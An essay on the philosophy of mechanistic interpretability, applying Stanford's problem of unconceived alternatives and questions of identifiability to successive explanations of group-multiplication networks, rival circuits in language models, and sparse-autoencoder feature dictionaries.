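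Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and more than 99.2% of the neurons at least partly followed the cosets of some subgroup. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, deleting every neuron without this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Their account also predicts that only the relative sign of the two contributions matters. When they reversed both signs, accuracy stayed at 100%, and when they reversed one, it fell to zero. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that neurons also respond to negative sums, the loss fell to a tiny fraction of what it had been, which the matrix account does not predict.

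They also re-examined the earlier evidence. They proved that functions that are constant on cosets tend to line up with particular representations, which explains why the weights looked like pieces of matrices. They argued that the scores follow the trace because the network in effect counts the cosets that the right answer and each possible answer share. They could not replicate the rest of the evidence, and found nothing to suggest that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

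### The vector-set account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrix account doesn't explain how ReLU could carry out the multiplication. The coset account requires only that two numbers cancel in the right cases. Many different sets of numbers would do that, and some of them would give a network that performs badly.

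They proposed that each representation $\rho$ acts on a small set of vectors and merely rearranges them. For shuffles of four cards, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards and the standard representation, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The score that one circuit gives to a possible answer z is

$$-\sum_{u,v\in B} u^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{\top}(u-v)\big)$$

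Here $B$ is the set of vectors, $u$ and $v$ are members of it, and $w$ is a fixed vector. Each pair of vectors has its own neuron, so five vectors need 25 neurons. Pairs in which $u$ and $v$ are the same vector contribute nothing, because the ReLU of zero is zero. If $z$ is the right answer, the matrix $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ leaves every vector unchanged, and the vectors in each remaining pair point away from each other, which makes the score high. A wrong answer maps some vectors onto others, and the minus sign then lowers the score.

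This account also explained a puzzling result in the matrix paper, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained, although all 100 have the properties that the two earlier teams reported. They discovered this when they tried to use their explanation to prove each network's accuracy and failed for the other half. They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where they knew the coset account was false, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the coset team's results were only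 weak evidence for it.

In the most recent work, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, which explains why some of these properties appear. The proof covers networks that square their sums instead of applying ReLU and that train on every possible pair, so it doesn't directly apply to the networks in the three earlier studies.

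### Whether the later accounts count as unconceived alternatives

Stanford's condition requires that each later account fit the earlier evidence about as well as its predecessor did, and that nobody had formulated the later account before.

The change from matrices to cosets comes close to meeting this condition. Cosets are standard mathematics, but later papers credit Stander and colleagues with the idea that these networks use them. Chughtai and colleagues tested their own algorithm in depth but did not compare it with the coset algorithm. The two accounts also conflict, because the hidden layer multiplies matrices in only one of them. It is less certain that the coset account fits the old evidence equally well. It fits the scores, the weights and the deletions, but Stander and colleagues failed to reproduce the finding that the hidden layer contains the product matrices. They therefore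 dispute that finding, which isn't quite the same as offering an account that fits it.

The change from cosets to vector sets meets the condition on evidence exactly, at least for single neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that the numbers a neuron assigns to the shuffles fit their description if and only if they fit both of the older ones. The idea was also new, and they had to coin a term for it. But it is less clearly a rival to the older descriptions, since it keeps their observations and adds an account of how the neurons fit together. It contradicts the matrix and coset papers only in their claims to completeness. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network, and Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could completely characterise the circuits that networks learn on the task.

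Stanford uses later acceptance to judge whether an alternative was serious. The coset account did not do very well by this standard, because it was the best description for only ten months before another team found it incomplete.

Darwin lacked both evidence and ideas about heredity that his successors had. The group networks were so small that Chughtai and colleagues had access to every weight and every possible input. They lacked only the hypothesis, so their case is a purer example of the problem of unconceived alternatives than most in the history of science.

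### The induction from interpretability's record

Stanford's new induction would go as follows for interpretability:

1. Researchers can trust an account because it passed their tests only if they considered the serious rivals that would also have passed.
2. In past cases, researchers accepted accounts while the evidence supported about equally well a rival that nobody had formulated.
3. Researchers still find and test accounts in much the same way, so present accounts probably have such rivals too.
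4. People should therefore not believe present accounts insofar as they rest on having passed those tests.

The first premise is sound, although interpretability researchers often don't eliminate rival hypotheses the way Stanford describes. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, collected several kinds of evidence for one algorithm. But such evidence counts against only the rivals that would have produced different results. Stander and colleagues similarly write that more than one theory can be consistent with observational data.

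Very few cases support the second premise. The group task provides one fairly good example and one partial one, and these are successive accounts of the same phenomenon. Ruhmkorff's objection to Stanford's sample applies here, because at most one of several conflicting accounts can be right, no matter how good researchers are at finding alternatives.

Modular addition is a less clear example. Researchers found that a small network used a Fourier-based method, now known as the Clock, which places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Others then found that networks with different training settings may instead average the two points on the circle, a method they called the Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. These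 findings show that people were wrong to expect other networks to work the same way and that a more general description was missing, but they do not show that the Clock was the wrong account of the network in which researchers found it.

Researchers also disagree about which past hypotheses failed. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset paper refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal, while Wu, Jaburi and colleagues regard the same two papers as partial descriptions of one mechanism. Anyone counting failures would have to settle such disputes first.

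Selective reporting could bias the count in either direction. A paper that overturns an accepted explanation is probably easier to publish than one that confirms it, so failures may be overrepresented among re-examined explanations. But a wrong explanation is counted only if somebody re-examines it. The group networks are small and take little compute to train, which made it easy for a second and third team to start from scratch. Doing this for a circuit in a large language model is much harder.

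The third premise requires an inference from toy tasks to the networks people use in practice. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observed that most work in the field had been on small or toy models, and that results from methods that scale better were often easy to misread. Stander and colleagues list their advantages over anyone studying a real-world model, including access to every possible input, a small network and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. If researchers miss serious alternatives under these conditions, they will presumably miss more in a language model.

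Toy tasks may also exaggerate the problem. Group theory has many overlapping structures, so there are nearly always several good descriptions of the same weights. Because representations and cosets are closely related, evidence for one looked like evidence for the other. Few people would expect a network's method for a task such as completing a name in a sentence to have so many near-equivalents, but nobody has measured whether it does.

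The conclusion also doesn't apply equally to every part of an account. All three teams found that individual neurons specialise in particular representations, and the proof by He and colleagues supports this. The explanation of how the neurons together compute the answer is what changed. A selective realist would therefore say that the field was right about the components and wrong about the algorithm. Unfortunately, interpretability researchers usually want to know the algorithm.

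Chakravartty's criterion for identifying the reliable parts in advance is whether people can manipulate them systematically, but it would not have helped much here. Chughtai and colleagues could destroy the network's performance by deleting the part of the hidden layer that they identified with $\rho(xy)$, and could improve it by replacing the neurons with the exact matrix entries. They could therefore manipulate this part of the network systematically, yet Stander and colleagues deny that it was performing matrix multiplication.

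The record is therefore good reason to doubt claims, based on correlations and deletions, to have fully explained a network. But it is far too small to show how often accepted explanations have unconceived rivals, or whether explanations that pass stricter tests have any.

### How networks differ from natural objects of study

Scientists who study nature usually have to infer what they can't observe, but nothing in a neural network is hidden at the lowest level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that anyone running a network can inspect each simulated neuron, trace its links to the others and see which neurons respond to a question. Researchers can copy a network exactly, change one number, see what happens and undo the change. They can also train a hundred more from different random starting points, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did. For the group task, they can run a network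 on every possible input in about two seconds.

These advantages make it much quicker to decide between rival hypotheses once somebody has stated them. Nineteenth-century physicists had to wait for Foucault's experiment on light, but a researcher who thinks of a new algorithm for the group task can test it the same afternoon. Easy access may also help researchers find new hypotheses. Stander and colleagues noticed cosets because they plotted a neuron's values and saw clumps. Because the group of five-card shuffles has only 156 subgroups, they could also check every subgroup for each neuron. That search was complete only for the question of which subgroup a neuron follows, and someone first had to think of asking about subgroups.

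Other features make networks harder to explain than a natural object or an ordinary computer program. No one designed the algorithm a network uses, so researchers can't consult its plans or ask its programmer. Training usually rewards only the output, though it may also favour small weights. It does not favour methods that people would find natural, and several methods may do equally well.

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ inside. Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network learns, and how many, depend on its random starting weights. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others. Electrons, by contrast, all have the same charge, so physicists who have measured the charge of one know the charge of the rest.

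Researchers also tend to borrow their hypotheses from procedures people already know. The matrix algorithm came from a textbook subject, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues guessed one of their key relations by analogy with an existing account of modular addition. This approach works well if networks tend to find the same structures as mathematicians, but it would fail if networks relied on concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. In a 2025 version of the paper, they write that the field depends on the conjecture that few or no vital concepts in networks are beyond human understanding.

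On balance, full access to a network makes it much easier for researchers to reject a wrong hypothesis, but only somewhat easier to think of the right one. Stanford's argument is about thinking of the right one, and the group case suggests that it applies to networks too, though researchers may overlook an alternative for months rather than decades if they keep looking.

### What philosophers of interpretability have said

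No published paper appears to apply Stanford's argument to neural networks by name. The closest is *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which cites him when discussing unconceived alternatives. That discussion is about whether a list of theories of consciousness is complete, not about the algorithms that networks run.

Philosophers have discussed related questions. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that people should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that a network learns, which is what needs explaining. They recommend strategies from the life sciences, such as looking for patterns, breaking a system into functional parts, locating those parts and manipulating them.

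One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers could explain the mistake after they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

Stanford took his main cases from biology. If Kästner and Crook are right to compare interpretability to biology, researchers who adopt biologists' methods may share their habit of missing alternatives. But they could also adopt the stricter standard that Novick and Scholl find in biology, which requires independent evidence for a proposed cause. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this, since experimenters can intervene on any part of them.

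Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They note that mechanisms exist at several levels, as in living things, where cells make up organs and organs make up animals. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that researchers may need several models for different purposes. They would judge a division of the network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

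Pluralism makes some apparently rival explanations compatible. For example, the Clock and the more abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe can both be correct accounts of the same network, so finding one does not refute the other. Pluralism doesn't help when two accounts disagree about the same step at the same level of abstraction. The hidden layer either computes the product of two matrices or does not, and anyone predicting the effect of an intervention needs to know which.

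A pluralist who has a true description that serves her purpose can also overlook a better one that would reveal a failure she has not thought to look for. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can suggest algorithms that nobody had considered. This would not have helped with the group task, because the trained networks got essentially every answer right. It is more promising for language models, which make many mistakes.

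## Rival explanations that pass the same causal tests

In the group-multiplication case, each account was replaced when somebody thought of a new one and found evidence that favoured it. Researchers can also have two incompatible explanations that both pass every test they know how to run.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to interpretability, where it means that exactly one explanation passes a given set of tests. When identifiability fails, researchers can write down the rival explanations but can't choose between them. Unconceived alternatives are a different problem, since an existing test might easily favour one of them if researchers knew to run the comparison.

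Testing known rivals still gives some evidence about unknown ones. If a researcher tests ten algorithms and four incompatible ones pass, then passing is weak evidence that an algorithm is correct, and others that nobody wrote down would probably pass too. If only one passes, the evidence for it is stronger, but how much stronger depends on how she chose the ten.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently significant brain activity, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper describes any interpretability study by three choices: the set $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations that the study admits, the distribution $\mu$ from which it draws tests, and a measure $D$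 of how wrong a prediction is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(N)$ is what the network $N$ does on test $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts. The study is identifiable if a single explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error. If the tests are interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then IIA is $1-L_\mu(e)$.

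If some explanation predicts every result, adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, while considering more candidates can only increase it. A study can therefore find a single best explanation just because it considered few candidates.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each explanation was an arrangement of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both were meant to explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms, but gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

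| What might not be unique | How they checked | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Ran every possible subnetwork by itself | 85 circuits made no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Listed the gates that fit each neuron's activations | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Ran interchange interventions for two candidate algorithms | Both reached an IIA of 1 |
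| The algorithm's location | Ran them on every suitable group of neurons | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond the fourth did not reduce them further. Training it to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly.

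The interpretation counts overstate the problem. For one circuit, the paper lists 24 interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are on" and another computes "neither input is on". The second can't be true unless the first is, so any two gates that differ only when the second is true and the first is false fit the activations equally well. For example, a later neuron that computes "not both" or "neither" gives the same output on every input as one that copies "not both". An interchange intervention can create the missing combination by taking each neuron's value from a different input, so it is a stricter test, and the algorithm search found far fewer explanations than the circuit search did.

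Some of the 24 explanations do differ in substance. In the other half, the same two neurons swap roles, so the one that computed "not both" now computes "neither". This is possible because each neuron has a different level of activation when neither, one or both inputs are true, so its meaning depends on where the researcher draws the line between true and false.

### Two algorithms with perfect scores

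For the same network, the paper lists every algorithm that reached an IIA of 1. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR did, at 12 locations in total. Two of these are copies of the other two with true and false exchanged, which leaves two different algorithms. The shorter one works out whether at least one input is on and whether not both are, then combines the two. The longer one works out whether both are on and whether neither is, uses this to determine whether exactly one is on, and then redundantly checks again that at least one is on.

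However, these two scores can't both be right if IIA covers every swap, as the paper's definition requires. In one of the listed matches for the shorter algorithm, the first neuron of the first layer represents "at least one is on". In one of the matches for the longer algorithm, that neuron represents "neither is on", and a different neuron represents "at least one is on". Suppose the base has both inputs off, the source has one on, and the experimenter copies the first neuron's value from source to base. The output should become true under the shorter algorithm but stay false under the longer one, where the neuron for "at least one is on" keeps its base value of false. The network can produce only one of these outputs, so at least one score must rest on a looser check than the published definition.

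A network can match two different algorithms exactly. For example, a network could add three numbers, a, b and c, by storing a + b, b + c and b, then computing (a + b) + (b + c) − b. This network matches both an algorithm that adds a and b first and then adds c, and one that adds b and c first and then adds a.

On the base input 1, 2, 3, the network stores a + b = 3, b + c = 5 and b = 2, and outputs 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. On the source input 4, 1, 2, it stores 5, 3 and 1. If the experimenter copies a + b from the source, the network outputs 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The algorithm that adds a and b first gives the same result, 5 + 3 = 8. If she copies b + c instead, the network outputs 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and the rival algorithm, which adds b and c first, gives 1 + 3 = 4. The same algebra works for any numbers, so both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 over all possible swaps.

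Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation must account for every part of the network. This would eliminate many rivals, but not the one here. Someone who thinks the network adds a and b first can say that the stored values b + c and b together represent c, their difference, and someone who prefers the rival can say that a + b and b together represent a. An investigator who had only thought of adding a and b first would get a perfect score, and nothing in her results would suggest another algorithm.

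### Alignment maps without restrictions

The alignment maps in the examples so far were simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes.

In outline, suppose every input produces a different pattern of activations in some layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then send each pattern to the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, even if the network never computed that value. An interchange intervention combines the variable's value from the source with everything else from the base. Usually no real input has this combination, so the researcher can choose an activation pattern to represent it that makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. If each possible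 answer has a pattern that produces it, she can do this for every swap, and the IIA is 1.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with randomly initialised, untrained language models. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models could not do the task, but the alignment maps still reached an IIA of 100%.

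Geiger, Harding and Icard used a causal condition to answer the triviality arguments against the claim that brains run algorithms. But a flexible enough map between a network and an algorithm can satisfy that condition even when the network doesn't run the algorithm, which revives those arguments. The condition rules out such cases only if something limits the map.

Most researchers require the alignment map to be linear. Distributed alignment search, for example, only rotates the activations. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The restriction makes a difference, since the alignments found using rotations in the random version of Alpaca failed the robustness checks.

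But a hypothesis consists of an algorithm and an alignment map, so assuming that the map is linear rules out every hypothesis with a non-linear map before any tests are run. Suppose a network represented whether a price is in range by giving two neurons the same sign if it is and opposite signs if it is not. No single direction in the activations would separate the two cases. A linear search could therefore score badly, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not keep track of whether the price is in range.

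Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. With linear maps, the results depend on an assumption about how networks store information, but without that restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers can partly test the assumption about storage by measuring how much error remains in the best linear explanation they can find. A large error means that linear explanations are not enough, but a small error doesn't show that the best explanation is unique, since the two ways of adding three numbers both use linear maps.

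### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't list every possible explanation of a language model, but they can look for more than one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 on indirect object identification. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its components and used gradient descent to find a small set of connections that does the task when all the others are switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

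The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each always ranked the correct name above the wrong one, although they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one of the circuits. That is about as much overlap as expected by chance. The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits for the task, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank with each addition. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and for each of the three, the search could find another good circuit that left it out.

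Earlier researchers had noticed that disabling an important attention head in a language model may cause others to take over its function. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because each works by itself, without anything having to fail first. Their results support this. Disabling the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, but the remaining network's accuracy falls to 46%, about chance, so the second circuit doesn't simply take over.

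It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. The search looks for any set of connections that produces the right answers when all the others are set to zero, which never happens in normal use. With 32,500 connections to choose from, gradient descent may put together a working circuit from parts that normally do something else. Finding a small circuit that performs a task is therefore not enough to show that the model performs the task that way.

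The two circuits might also carry out the same steps with different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that this can happen. It studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target.

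The researchers wanted to know whether models use different mechanisms for common and rare words. They made four sets of prompts, each with words of a different frequency, and a fifth set that mixed the frequencies. They then ran ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output, three times on each set. This gave 15 circuits for each of five models, or 75 in total.

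The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same set of prompts shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either. For circuits from different sets the figure was 36.6%. But these differences hardly affected what the circuits could do:

- Connections that ACDC found for only one set of prompts improved accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
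- In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
- A circuit from one run did about as well on the prompts from another run of the same kind, with a ratio of accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models that used two mechanisms, one for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer, and their method distinguished the two. This makes it less likely that their tests were too weak to detect separate mechanisms in the Pythia models. They conclude that ACDC samples from a set of equivalent circuits, so no single run identifies the mechanism.

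For one simple task, much of the variation between circuits is noise in the search, but the steps may still differ from case to case. Part of the evidence for a shared mechanism is that when the researchers exchanged activations between common and rare words, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they replaced all the activations at the position where the model makes its prediction. Once the model has found the target word, this swap would work however the earlier layers had found it. The researchers also compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences at particular word positions or in the features within a component. The GPT-2 circuits are a harder case because they overlap by only 4.1%, which leaves hardly any shared connections that could be the common mechanism.

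### Disjoint groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons instead of connections. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had asked the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but it answered "Simba" after researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

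He wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. He tested three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on the questions that each could answer. For every question he picked 12 influential neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the first step's answer on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

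A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Among questions where the whole group changed the answer, 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma had two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer by itself.

The disjoint subsets mostly appeared when the model was unsure. Among questions where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, 13 of 15 had them, compared with 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. An unsure model needs only a small push, which many different subsets can provide. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

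This is a pilot study by one author, with no more than 11 questions per model. He identified the disjoint subsets by comparing the model's scores for the two answers, and did not check that the model would write the different answer. The subsets come from 12 neurons he had already selected, so the study could not find rivals outside that group. It still shows that a set of neurons can change the answer without the answer depending on those neurons in particular.

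### Judging explanations by their use

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and several can do so at once. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that swapping activations in the dimensions it finds can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

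This is a reasonable standard as long as the use stays close to the tests. Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how it can fail. He found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about another capital, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they apparently held no information about any particular city. Someone could use them to lower the model's confidence, but not to change which capital it gives for France.

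Two explanations that agree on every test so far can still disagree about new inputs, and then at most one of them will remain useful. An auditor who receives two such explanations of the same system needs to know which will hold in untested situations. A statistical guarantee that one is faithful to the network on the tested inputs would not answer this, because the other might have the same guarantee.

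The pragmatic view doesn't remove the problem for people who believe that a network really runs one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they depend on identifiability more than anyone, because they need the evidence to single out that algorithm.

### Simplicity and other explanatory virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one that unifies the most facts. Philosophers call such qualities explanatory virtues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. In some of the cases above, a preference for simplicity selects the shorter XOR algorithm over the one with a redundant check and rules out most of the interpretations that differ only on impossible combinations.

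Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can single out one explanation. In their experiments, keeping only the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one. They also ask whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron than its rival.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which no such preference can work. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so either node alone is enough to compute X. The possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, the experimenter sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full network's.

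| Circuit | Correct by itself? | Correct when the experimenter sets A to 1 and X is 0? | Correct when the experimenter sets B to 1 and X is 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Only when X is 0 | No | No |

Three circuits pass the ordinary test in the second column. Simplicity rules out the circuit with both nodes, which leaves A alone and B alone. But swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so these two circuits are equally simple, equally unified and equal in every other respect that doesn't depend on the nodes' names. A rule could prefer one circuit only by treating the nodes differently, which would be arbitrary.

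The tests in the last two columns distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1. Under circuit B, the output would be 0, because A would have no effect. Only the circuit with both nodes gets every case right, but in this example a preference for small circuits would have made the researcher discard it before running the test that supports it.

More tests are not always enough, however. The network that adds three numbers has the same symmetry, because exchanging a and c turns one algorithm into the other. Researchers therefore can't use simplicity to choose between the two algorithms. They can't use interchange interventions either, because both algorithms correctly predict the result of every swap.

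In the example with A and B, the researchers knew about both routes, so they knew which nodes to intervene on. In a large network, some routes may operate only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the interventions that would separate them as an open problem. A researcher who has thought of only one route has little reason to look for such an intervention.

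## Hypotheses that current methods or human concepts cannot express

Researchers already had everything they needed to state most of the rival hypotheses discussed so far. Stander and colleagues described their cosets with textbook mathematics, and the coset account had been missing only because nobody had thought of it. When that is the only obstacle, more researchers, more time, or software that proposes candidate hypotheses can overcome it.

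Researchers can also miss a hypothesis because their method can't express it. For example, a search limited to linear alignment maps can't find a variable encoded in whether two neurons' activations have the same sign. More searching with the same method won't help, so researchers need a method that allows more kinds of answer.

Finally, a hypothesis may depend on a concept that people don't have. Somebody would have to learn the concept before anyone could state the hypothesis, and perhaps nobody could learn it.

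Interpretability methods can have trouble even with concepts that people understand well. For example, one of the most popular methods has trouble describing how language models represent weekdays.

### The assumptions behind a feature dictionary

To propose an algorithm, researchers must decide what its variables are, and many now look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. The list is called a feature dictionary, and researchers interpret each direction as a concept that the network uses.

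In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training minimises

$$\|x-zD\|^2+\lambda R(z),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$$

$x$ is a set of activations, each row of $D$ is a direction, and $z$ lists how much of each direction to use. The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from $x$. $R(z)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of directions in use small, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and training adjusts $W$ and $D$. Because ReLU never gives a negative number, a direction is either absent or present to some degree.

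For example, a dictionary might rebuild the activations for "Monday" by adding four units of a direction that is active on weekdays and two units of a direction that is active on the beginnings of things. Researchers would label each direction based on the texts on which it is active.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume, before they see any results, that a network uses only a few of its concepts at once and that each concept lies along a single direction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses sparse autoencoders to illustrate theory-ladenness, the idea that what people observe depends on the theory they already hold. Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to find, but it still depends on theory, because no method can, in general, separate data into its underlying factors without some assumption about those factors.

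Even choosing a type of sparse autoencoder involves an assumption. One type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values in $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Its users assume that a concept with a small value rarely matters.

A low reconstruction error doesn't confirm these assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with low error must preserve the shape of the activations, but may still break it up in a way that makes it hard to recognise.

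### Weekdays and months in circles

The best-known hypothesis outside this framework comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The models do the same with months. If the days are numbered $\alpha=0$ to $6$, each day sits near the point

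$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

A feature dictionary could rebuild this circle from directions for the cosine, the sine and their opposites, but neither coordinate means much by itself. Engels and colleagues therefore wanted to test whether a two-dimensional feature is a single feature or two that researchers have combined. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and two breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually active.

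This changes the standard picture of activations as a sum of directions:

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad x=\sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

On the left, each $f_i$ is one number that sets how far to go in the direction $v_i$. On the right, $\mathbf{f}_i$ can be a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, and $V_i$ holds the directions that span the circle's plane. The hypothesis space now includes concepts that take up several dimensions.

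Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and picked out the circles by eye. GPT-2 had circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. When the researchers later scored 1,000 groups on how hard each was to reduce, the three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. So the dictionary already contained the pieces of each circle, but nobody could have seen the circle by labelling the directions one by one.

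To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of that layer's activations to their average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations. When they tried many positions in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the angle encodes the day.

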